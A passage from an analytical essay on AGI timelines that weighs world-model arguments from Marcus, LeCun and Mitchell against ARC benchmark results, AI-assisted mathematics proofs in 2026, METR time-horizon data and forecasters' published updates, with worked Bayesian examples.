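| The same problems in disguised words | 2022 | Partly, in 2024 | Reinforcement learning and written reasoning |
| Multiplying large numbers | 2023 | 2023, by systems that can run code | Tools |
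| Combining two facts in a single pass | 2023–24 | Partly, by 2026 | Newer and larger models; written reasoning where allowed |
| School mathematics with irrelevant remarks | 2024 | Partly, in 2024 | Reinforcement learning and written reasoning |
| Puzzles with very long solutions | 2025 | 2025, by systems that can run code | Tools |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 2025 | 2026 | Newer reasoning models; writing and testing programs |
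| ARC-AGI-3 games | March 2026 | September 2026 | Newer models that keep their reasoning and write down rules |
| Matching photographs of rooms | 2026 | Open | Fine-tuning helps |

Increasing model size alone explains few of these changes. Most of the progress came after developers trained models to reason in writing, and much of the rest came from letting them run code or keep notes.

### What a quick repair is worth as evidence

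If failures of this kind usually disappear within a year or two, a new one is weak evidence that present methods have reached a limit. But the ten rows aren't independent evidence, because one change, training models to reason in writing, improved performance on the block problems, ARC-AGI-1 and school mathematics at about the same time. A forecaster who counts each improvement separately will move too far towards the sufficiency hypothesis (S).

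The list is also limited to failures that a program can score automatically, which makes them easy both to track and to train on. No leaderboard measures how often systems misunderstand what a client wants, so nobody can say whether they have improved as quickly at understanding clients.

Developers have strong reasons to train for a famous test. By the end of 2025, all four major American labs were reporting ARC scores when they released models. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that even carefully designed sets of fixed puzzles become vulnerable as developers target them with training data. Anthropic hasn't explained why Opus 5 did so much better than earlier models at the games, and The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes.

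Two results suggest that success on ARC-AGI-2 often reflects practice with that kind of puzzle. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, close to Claude Sonnet 5.5's 83.9%. But on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, Inkling scores 2.6% and Sonnet 72.4%. The test setup may account for part of this gap, but a high score on the puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee an ability to learn new games. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, even though a model that small has far less general knowledge than a large language model.

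Quickly fixing a failure is weaker evidence when labs have trained for the test, but a failure that lasts despite that training is still strong evidence. Suppose that, if nobody trains for a new test, a failure on it has an 80% chance of disappearing within a year if S is true and a 40% chance if S is false. In the running example, its disappearance would raise the forecast for AGI by 2030 from 48% to 56%. If developers do train for the test, suppose the chances become 90% and 75%. The failure's disappearance would then raise the forecast to only 50%, while its persistence would lower the forecast to 36%.

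The ARC Prize Foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Models will almost certainly do badly at first, because ARC Prize designs each version around what current models can't do. A low score at launch should therefore barely affect forecasts, and how long models take to catch up will be more informative. They took about five years to catch up on ARC-AGI-1, at most 15 months on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months on ARC-AGI-3, at least for models that can keep their reasoning.

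The record is also evidence about how long a missing invention would take to arrive. In 2022, companies didn't yet use reinforcement learning to train their language models to reason at length. Anyone who said then that larger models alone would never solve the disguised block problems may well have been right, but within about two years developers had found an addition that let models solve half of them. If this leads a forecaster to raise the probability of AGI by 2030 without S from 15% to 25%, their overall forecast rises from 48% to 52%, even if their view of S doesn't change.

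## From world models to timelines: the arguments premise by premise

People use world models to argue for both late and early dates for AGI. The argument for a late date has four premises:

1. AGI needs a robust world model.
2. Present language models lack one.
3. More scale, reinforcement learning and tools will not supply it.
4. Whatever does supply it will take a long time to arrive.

Marcus and LeCun defend the first three. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* reports that Marcus told an audience in December 2025 that language models lack world models and mainly give people a chance to think about what AGI would be like. LeCun left Meta at about the same time to start AMI Labs, which is building a different kind of AI. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he was still arguing that training on text alone will never produce human-level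 intelligence.

Mitchell makes a weaker claim, that nobody has strong evidence of abstract world models in language models. Chollet fits the argument poorly because he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, regardless of what it contains. The claim about how long a replacement would take gets the least attention of the four, although the other three don't imply a late date for AGI without it.

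### Does AGI need a world model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine could react to what it senses without representing anything. Engineers have since built capable agents with no separate world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent must still have learned a world model if it can reach a wide enough range of goals.

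Their theorem concerns an agent in a world with a finite number of states. In state s the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the workshop and then pressing a button, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

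Richens and colleagues show how to recover the probabilities by giving the agent goals and watching what it chooses. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, and researchers want to find out how often the door opens:

1. They offer the robot two ways to succeed. It can bet that the door will open at most k times in 100 pushes, or that it will open more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of the bets.
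2. A competent robot takes the bet it is more likely to win.
3. They repeat the offer with different values of k. If the robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 70, the door opens about 70% of the time.

Repeating this for every state and action gives a model of the whole environment. If P is a true probability and P̂ is the recovered one, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

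The table applies this formula to an event with a probability of 0.7.

| Depth of goals | Largest error, agent at least 90% as successful as the best possible | Largest error, agent at least 10% as successful |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

So an agent that succeeds often enough at very long tasks must have an accurate model, even if it usually fails. But an agent that optimizes only for the next state doesn't need one. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

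The real world doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, but some of them can be relaxed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random, provided they are more than half as successful as the best possible agent. It also shows that a smaller set of goals is enough. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still had a low average error.

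The theorem supports the premise that AGI needs a world model, but only in a weak sense. It shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to predict the environment. It doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or that the information has a compact form. A bag of heuristics that led to the right choices would also count as a world model in this sense. Zhu likewise notes that one can view any policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing a world model. Marcus uses the term for something explicit that a system can consult and update. Someone who relies on the theorem to show that AGI needs a world model, and then on Marcus's definition to show that language models lack one, is using the term in two different senses, so the two premises don't combine into a valid argument.

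The theorem also makes competent behaviour evidence of a world model. Suppose an agent can take an unfamiliar program and fix bugs, add features and undo its own mistakes, each over hundreds of steps. By the theorem's logic, it probably has a good predictive model of software, even if probes find only incoherent representations. A sceptic can reply that the agent is less competent than it looks, or that AGI needs a better kind of model, but can't accept the competence and deny that the agent has any model.

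However, the required model may leave out rare events. A delivery robot could do very well without learning what happens on the one day a year when a bridge closes. The model may also leave out causes. If a warning light and an alarm always come on together, a robot can plan well without knowing which one triggers the other, as long as nobody unplugs the light. Richens and colleagues draw on earlier work by two of them to argue that coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The taxi network's trouble with detours shows that this difference matters in practice.

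LeCun could also welcome one of their conclusions. If every general agent must learn a model of its world, developers lose one of the main reasons against building that model explicitly.

### Do present language models lack one?

If a world model only has to be decodable, this premise is false, at least for many domains. Researchers have also shown that networks use some of the states that probes can read. The best evidence for the premise is that the taxi and orbit networks did badly on coherence and transfer.

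The sceptics deny different things. Marcus mainly denies coherence, since he thinks language models keep no stable, up-to-date record of the world. LeCun denies that they can predict how actions will change the physical world. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT uses its internal board but doubts that the board is abstract. She compares it to Ptolemy's model of the planets, which used many extra circles to get its predictions right.

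GPT-6 Astra wrote down rules for unfamiliar games, which makes it hard to flatly deny that full systems can have coherent world models. But sceptics can still say that these systems lack a coherent model of an office or a hospital, which is far less predictable than a game.

Marcus's favourite evidence is hallucination, in which a model generates false statements as if they were facts. In 2023 he wrote that he had been complaining about it for 22 years and that the promised solutions had never arrived. A model that invents someone's address doesn't seem to be using anything like a database of people and their addresses, because with one it could look up the entry or find that there wasn't one.

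Hallucination rates vary widely between current models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often, when a model doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In October and November 2026, this rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting.

These rates depend on how often a model declines to answer as well as on its knowledge. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and so demonstrate the same knowledge of the world. A model with a 59% rate gives wrong answers to 236 of the other 400 questions, while one with a 4% rate gives 16 wrong answers and declines to answer 384. A model that declined to answer every question would have a rate of zero.

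The rates are therefore poor evidence about whether a model represents the world coherently. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the 59% rate, also got a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its reasoning. The range is evidence against the view that language models inevitably invent facts, since one leading model rarely does so on this test. It also shows that some of the most capable systems still often fail to admit ignorance, which would be a serious fault in an employee.

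Researchers could better test Marcus's claim by checking a system's answers for contradictions. They could ask about the same person or company in many ways, change one fact, and see whether all the related answers change with it. Someone who kept a proper record would pass easily.

### Can present methods supply what is missing?

In Hoffmann's interview *'Not on the Best Path'*, Marcus argued that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that nobody would solve physics with systems that fail at a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of size eight. He would rather combine the causal reasoning of the best scientists with the power of computers. The puzzle is a weak example, because any system that can run code can solve it.

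LeCun's argument is about data. He estimates that the text on the public internet comes to 20–30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about two megabytes a second reach the brain through the optic nerve:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

On this estimate, a small child has received as much data through the eyes alone as the largest language models receive from text.

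But bytes are a crude measure of what someone can learn. Most of what a child sees is almost identical to what they saw a moment earlier. Children born blind also develop human intelligence without visual data, although LeCun could reply that they learn about the physical world by touching it and moving through it. The main problem for this premise is that present methods aren't limited to text. Developers also train models on images and use reinforcement learning to let them learn from the results of their own actions. So the sufficiency hypothesis (S) could be true even if LeCun is right about text.

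He also points to what machines still can't do. 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) quotes him as saying that no robot can do a task without training for it and no car is fully self-driving, while any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the teenager has had more than a decade of experience with moving objects, but it is still good evidence of a gap in physical skills. How much this gap affects a timeline depends on the milestone. An automated coder doesn't have to drive, and the LEAP panel's definition of AGI excludes physical tasks.

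*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero released a study in late October 2026 arguing that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If this result holds up, developers may be wasting effort on size. But S allows them to improve their data, and a better picture of the world doesn't necessarily make the small model better at people's jobs.

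Mitchell suggests a more interesting reason to doubt that scaling is enough. She guesses that people form abstract models because they have little working memory, think slowly and can't memorize millions of special rules. A huge network can memorize them, so training may be less likely to give it a compact model, and developers may need to constrain it to get one. If she is right, larger models should stay brittle in unfamiliar situations, but the rapid progress on unfamiliar games is evidence against that.

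### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics provides the best recent evidence of how far present methods can go. De Toffoli and Duede describe how quickly the results came in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. OpenAI released a proof resolving the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids in September, and hundreds of other results in October.

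In October OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as solving some famously difficult problems exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

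On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which gives the tightest possible estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof consists of 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers on 21 November.

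Few people had expected this so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Metaculus forecasts had pointed to the 2040s as recently as July and to 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many forecasters don't update their numbers often, so they probably expected it somewhat sooner than those dates.

LeCun and Marcus both have a reply. LeCun argues that language models do well at mathematics and programming because these involve predictable sequences of symbols, while most of the real world is much harder to predict. He adds that in other fields AI just replays knowledge that people have already accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

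Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks it depended on resources that other fields lack. These included Alpöge, who guided the work, as well as Lean and its library mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics written by at least hundreds of people over several years. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

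Alpöge's account supports part of this. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but he chose the approach and found a simpler problem to imitate, so a milestone that requires AI to work without people is further off than the result alone might suggest. Marcus's remark that he had heard of no new techniques is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's description, which includes new ideas from the simpler problem and a suggestion from Claude that astonished him. Marcus also criticizes the proof for being 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and that the real one is 60,000.

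Even 60,000 pages are far too many for anyone to absorb. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people understanding, and that these proofs don't. This is a serious complaint about what mathematicians stand to gain, but it matters less for a forecast, where it is enough that AI can find very long arguments in which every step is correct.

The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude writes software and answers questions about law and medicine. The better objection is that a program can check mathematics perfectly. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can reliably tell whether an attempt succeeded, and no program can do that for a negotiation or a treatment plan.

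But fields other than mathematics are checkable too. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should generalize to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. An experiment in AI research is slower and noisier than a run of Lean, but researchers can often tell from the resulting number whether an idea worked. If checkability is the real limit, AI might automate much of coding and AI research years before it can run a hospital.

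The size of the update depends on how likely these results were without S. Suppose they had a 30% chance of appearing by now if S is true and a 15% chance if it is false. In the running example, the forecast for AGI by 2030 would rise from 48% to 56%. Marcus would object that 15% is too low, because he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. If the results had a 25% chance of appearing without S, the forecast would rise only to 50%. But AI that is good at checkable research might also help to find the missing invention. If that raised the chance of AGI by 2030 without S from 15% to 25%, the forecast would reach 54%. So someone who accepts most of the sceptics' reply may still have a reason to expect AGI sooner.

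### How long would a replacement take?

If present methods can't reach AGI, its date depends on when better ones arrive. LeCun hopes to develop them at AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The company plans to build systems that learn about the physical world by watching it and predict the effects of their actions, so that a robot could carry out tasks it had never practised.

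LeCun expects AI to advance gradually in many fields and dismisses the idea that a superhuman system could suddenly appear. But gradual progress can still be fast. A company with a billion dollars is already working on his design, so if it is right, we should expect a shorter wait for AGI than if nobody had a plan.

Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, makes a more general argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He grants that AGI may need a new paradigm and asks how big a change would be needed. As he reads them, LeCun thinks the field went wrong with language models, so AGI could still use deep learning, while Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander dates the transformer to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010, and uses these dates to estimate when to expect the next advance of each size.

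For this he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a number of years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the law assumes that today is a random moment in the interval between two advances. If the last one came a years ago, then

P(next advance within x years) = x / (a + x)

This calculation gives a 25% chance that an advance as important as the transformer, which is nine years old, will arrive within three years. For an advance as important as deep learning, which is sixteen years old, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks language models are a dead end should see a substantial chance of the missing idea arriving in the next three to five years. The table applies the same calculation to two other advances on his list.

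| Last advance of similar size | Years ago | Chance of another within 4 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning (2024) | 2 | 67% | 83% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 31% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 20% | 38% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 6% | 14% |

The answer therefore depends heavily on how much is missing, which is what people disagree about. Another advance as big as transformers might also not be the right one. If the sceptics are right, transformers themselves didn't lead to AGI. If the next advance of that size has an even chance of supplying what is missing, the 31% falls to about 15%, the figure in the running example. That figure doesn't account for turning the idea into a working product.

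Alexander expects this last step to be quick. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up, and companies now have the computers. His argument is plausible if the new method runs well on the same chips and uses data that companies already have. It is less convincing for something like LeCun's programme, which might need years of new recordings from robots and cameras.

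By contrast, one commenter on the LessWrong post *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* argues that the success of language models is the only reason to expect AGI very soon. On this view, anyone who thinks they won't scale to AGI has no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding one. AI might find one, but the commenter thinks it would presumably have to surpass human researchers first.

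That last condition looks too strict after the autumn of 2026. Claude didn't have to be better than Alpöge at everything to help him prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an AI that runs experiments very well but chooses them poorly could still speed up a search that people direct. Alexander also points out that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate, which neuroscience can't match. But he assumes that if scaling stops working, the big labs will need only a few months to find a replacement among ideas they already have. The quick arrival of written reasoning supports this, but one success is weak evidence for a general rule.

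The two premises that set the date, that a different approach is necessary and that it will take decades, are also in tension. Marcus regards Astra's written rules as a vindication of his campaign for symbolic methods. But if the rules are a refinement of present methods, those methods have supplied some of what he thought they couldn't, and if they count as a new invention, it arrived quickly. A sceptic can reasonably say that most of the world model is still missing, but can't use Astra's success as evidence for both premises.

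### The argument for short timelines

The best-known argument from world models to early AGI starts from an idea associated with Sutskever, that because text describes a world, the best way to predict text is to model whatever produced it. Suppose a chemistry report lists the ingredients of a mixture and continues "The solution turned". Someone who understood the reaction could predict the colour. The other premises are that probes have found such models inside networks and that these models improve with scale. The conclusion is that AGI is therefore near.

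The idea about prediction has held up better than many people expected, as the representation of the board inside Othello-GPT shows. But good prediction doesn't require a model of the causes. A network might have learned from thousands of similar reports that "blue" is common after those ingredients. For one kind of network in the orbit experiments, fitting an ellipse to past positions worked better than calculating the force. A perfect predictor could use fewer shortcuts, but no real model is close to perfect on ordinary text.

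The theorem about agents doesn't fill this gap, because it applies to systems that pursue goals over many steps, and a model that only predicts the next token doesn't do that. The theorem becomes more relevant once developers use reinforcement learning to train the model on long tasks. The abilities of agents are therefore a better argument for short timelines than claims about what prediction must involve.

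The argument from probes also goes further than the evidence. Probes have found board positions, dates and rough locations, but not a general model of the world. Larger models represent some of these things more accurately, but much of the progress on tests of planning and unfamiliar puzzles came from written reasoning and tools. We couldn't have predicted that progress from how representations improve with scale.

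The argument's biggest leap is its last step, from having an accurate world model to being able to achieve things. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games has an excellent internal representation of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves, not good ones. An AGI would also have to choose sensible goals, learn on the job and keep a long project on course.

Even if AGI required only a world model, the argument would not imply a date. Someone could have made the same argument about GPT-2 in 2019, and it would be no less valid if AGI arrived in 2060. The claim that AGI is near needs separate evidence, such as how quickly systems are mastering longer tasks.

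### Where the dates come from

The argument for a late date depends almost entirely on the claims that present methods will fall short and that a replacement will be slow to develop. Someone can accept that AGI needs a robust world model and that current systems lack one, and still predict AGI in 2029 because they expect the next generation to have one. The argument for an early date depends on an assumption about the speed of progress that usually goes unstated.

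In the running example, the forecaster gives a 52% chance that AGI will not arrive by 2030. Of those 52 percentage points, 34 come from cases in which S is false and no replacement arrives in time, and 18 from cases in which present methods are enough but need longer. A forecaster who became certain of S would still give a 30% chance that AGI arrives after 2030.

Findings about world models are most directly evidence about whether current systems have world models and whether training on prediction tends to produce them. Neither claim is enough by itself to estimate when AGI will arrive. The findings can also help show whether present methods will fall short, but that requires testing full systems over several generations.

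Probes and coherence tests cannot show how long a missing invention would take or how quickly companies will improve their existing systems. To estimate either, forecasters need evidence about the pace of research and how fast systems' abilities are growing.

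## What has moved forecasters

Several forecasters have published their probabilities, reasons and later corrections, so we can check whether findings about world models changed their timelines and, if not, what did.

### General reasoning as a crux

In June 2024, the LessWrong writer eggsyntax made five predictions in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*. That November, after OpenAI released o1-preview, eggsyntax revised all five in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*.

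| Prediction | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving at block and ARC puzzles as they scale | 75% | 100% |
| Models alone reach 85% on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4), with simple tools, can reach 85% on ARC | 60% | 75% |
| The generation after that can, with the same tools | 75% | 90% |
| The current architecture, with tools, improves enough to do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

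The last prediction is close to the sufficiency hypothesis (S). Raising the prediction's probability from 65% to 80% makes sense if the new evidence was about 2.2 times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. Updating S by the same ratio in the running example would raise the forecast for AGI by 2030 from 48% to 57%.

The most important new evidence was o1-preview solving about half of the disguised block problems. Eggsyntax conceded that the model used much more computing power per answer than earlier models, but thought this hardly mattered because companies would be willing to pay for better answers to research problems. A month later, o3 scored above 85% on the first set of ARC puzzles, arguably an outcome that eggsyntax had just given a 20% chance.

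Eggsyntax then tested whether models could do scientific research in invented toy domains, and found that they could, though unreliably. In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax calls the question answered "to my satisfaction" and gives an 80% chance that language models will reach AGI. The unreliability didn't worry eggsyntax much, because research by METR, an organization that tests what AI agents can do, suggested that models become more reliable at a fairly predictable rate.

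World models play a small part in this record. The June post mentions them once, as a reason to reject the view that language models are "stochastic parrots" that only do shallow statistics. In a comment on the November post, eggsyntax listed internal "globes and game boards" among the background reasons for doubting that view, along with sceptics' many failed predictions about what models would never do. The probing results may have helped set the original 65%, but eggsyntax didn't cite them as a reason for raising it.

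### How METR measures task length

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, describes a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. It works like this:

1. People with the right expertise carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures.

The curve has the form

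P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. In early 2025, leading models almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time at tasks that took more than about four hours.

A five-hour horizon means that a model has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a human expert new to the project five hours, not that the model can work for five hours. The project's regular staff might be much faster than that expert. The model's horizon at 80% reliability is also much shorter.

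Forecasters extend the trend using its doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours at the end of 2025. Reaching a month of work, or about 167 hours, would take about five more doublings. That would take almost three years at METR's first estimate of seven months per doubling, or about 20 months at four months per doubling, which is closer to the pace since 2024.

The data behind the curve can be sparse. Leading models' horizons were between one and four hours for most of 2025, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were that long. If a model has an even chance of completing each of 14 tasks, its measured success rate will typically be off by about 13 percentage points. A trend across many models is more reliable than any one model's score, but all the models attempt the same few tasks.

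### Cole Wyeth's bet

Cole Wyeth, who researches mathematical theories of ideal agents, thought people were reading far too much into METR's task-length graph. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, from 2025, points out that METR's own extrapolation had AI completing month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. Wyeth thought important new ideas took at least a month, and perhaps as long as a PhD, so the graph suggested human-level AI between the middle of 2030 and 2040, which was about Wyeth's own median.

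Wyeth also objected to the argument that AI would speed up its own development by automating coding. Faster coding leads to AGI only if rapid trial and error with current methods can get there, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

Kokotajlo replied that *AI 2027* was nearly finished when the graph came out. He recalled feeling slightly relieved, because the graph pointed to a later date than he expected. His median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario, mostly for other reasons.

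The two bet on whether models would reach an eight-hour horizon by 2027. According to another LessWrong user's summary, Wyeth expected progress to stall at 4–16 hours because longer tasks would require models to develop a sophisticated understanding of the problem. A claim like this about world models can matter to a forecast because it predicts where a trend in measured abilities will stop.

Wyeth conceded the bet in early 2026, after METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, and Kokotajlo asked for the money to go to the charity GiveDirectly. Wyeth had expected for a couple of months to lose, but was still surprised by the model's score. Wyeth now thought very short timelines were more likely than not, with a long tail of later dates.

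Wyeth underestimated how far written reasoning would scale and doubted that reinforcement learning would work with the same techniques as text prediction. But Wyeth's prediction that it would be hard to get models to reason in activations instead of words seemed to have held up. In late 2025, Wyeth still thought models were weakest at long sequences of decisions, such as playing Pokémon.

The bet doesn't settle whether long tasks require good internal models, because Opus 4.6 could have reached the same horizon with or without them. Wyeth also said the METR score wasn't the main reason for the change of mind. Another participant in the original discussion had expected models to pass METR's eight-hour tests without becoming equally useful in real jobs, so Wyeth's loss gave that person no reason to change their forecast.

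### Three updates in 2026

The AI Futures Project published updates in April, August and November 2026. The first two give dates for an automated coder and the third mainly for a superhuman AI researcher, so they don't form a single series.

| Update | Main new inputs | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Faster growth in METR's time horizon; Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated coder: late 2029 to mid-2028 | Automated coder: early 2032 to mid-2030 |
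| August | How much AI speeds up coding; revenue | Automated coder: November 2027 | Automated coder: January 2030 |
| November | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic | Superhuman AI researcher: 2028 to 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to a new version of METR's measure and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. They also cited the annualized revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

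Kokotajlo also changed his forecast based on his own judgement. He had assumed that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. On a steady exponential trend, reaching one-year tasks takes about 1.6 fewer doublings than reaching three-year tasks, which brings the date forward by about six months at his new rate.

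By August the group wanted something better than time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite number would be enough. Their preferred alternative was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide and d is the doubling time of u − 1, then

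time remaining = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months, which give a date of May 2028. The table varies today's uplift and holds his other two numbers fixed.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | May 2029 |
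| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average from an April survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |

The answer depends heavily on whom you believe about present-day productivity. METR thought its study underestimated uplift because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk working without it. Anthropic's staff probably overestimated it, but the survey average rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and Lifland and colleagues argue that a constant bias wouldn't explain that.

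The three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The group described the overall change since its last forecast as slight. It assumed in its forecasts that development would go as fast as technically feasible.

### METR's November estimate

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

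Five days later, Lifland and colleagues said this report was the largest single reason for their new forecast. They took it to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. That is a much stronger claim than saying AI makes staff 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power for experiments. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

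The group then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027.
- Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027.
- Keeping only the runs of their own model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May.

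All the forecasters concluded that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The agreement between methods supports this conclusion only modestly, because much of the data comes from one company. The three methods had also agreed in August, three months before a result that was very unlikely under the group's model.

METR's estimate affects a different part of the forecast from most findings about world models. It is weak evidence about whether present methods are enough, but strong evidence about how quickly companies can improve them. Suppose it raises the probability of AGI by 2030 from 70% to 85% if S is true, and from 15% to 25% if S is false, because faster research might also find the missing invention. The forecast in the running example then rises from 48% to 61%, with no change in P(S).

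*Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) doubts that transformers will lead to transformative AI, but still expects it in 2–10 years. It considers the shorter end of that range more likely now that transformers are more capable, because they could speed up the search for a better architecture.

### Other forecasters' reasons

The same kinds of evidence have moved people in both directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes a shift towards later dates because progress in 2025 hadn't been unusually fast. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, partly because of AI performance on very large software projects whose results are easy to check.

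In mid-January 2026, a METR staff member's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By February, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) called the forecaster's software forecasts "much too conservative". Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours.

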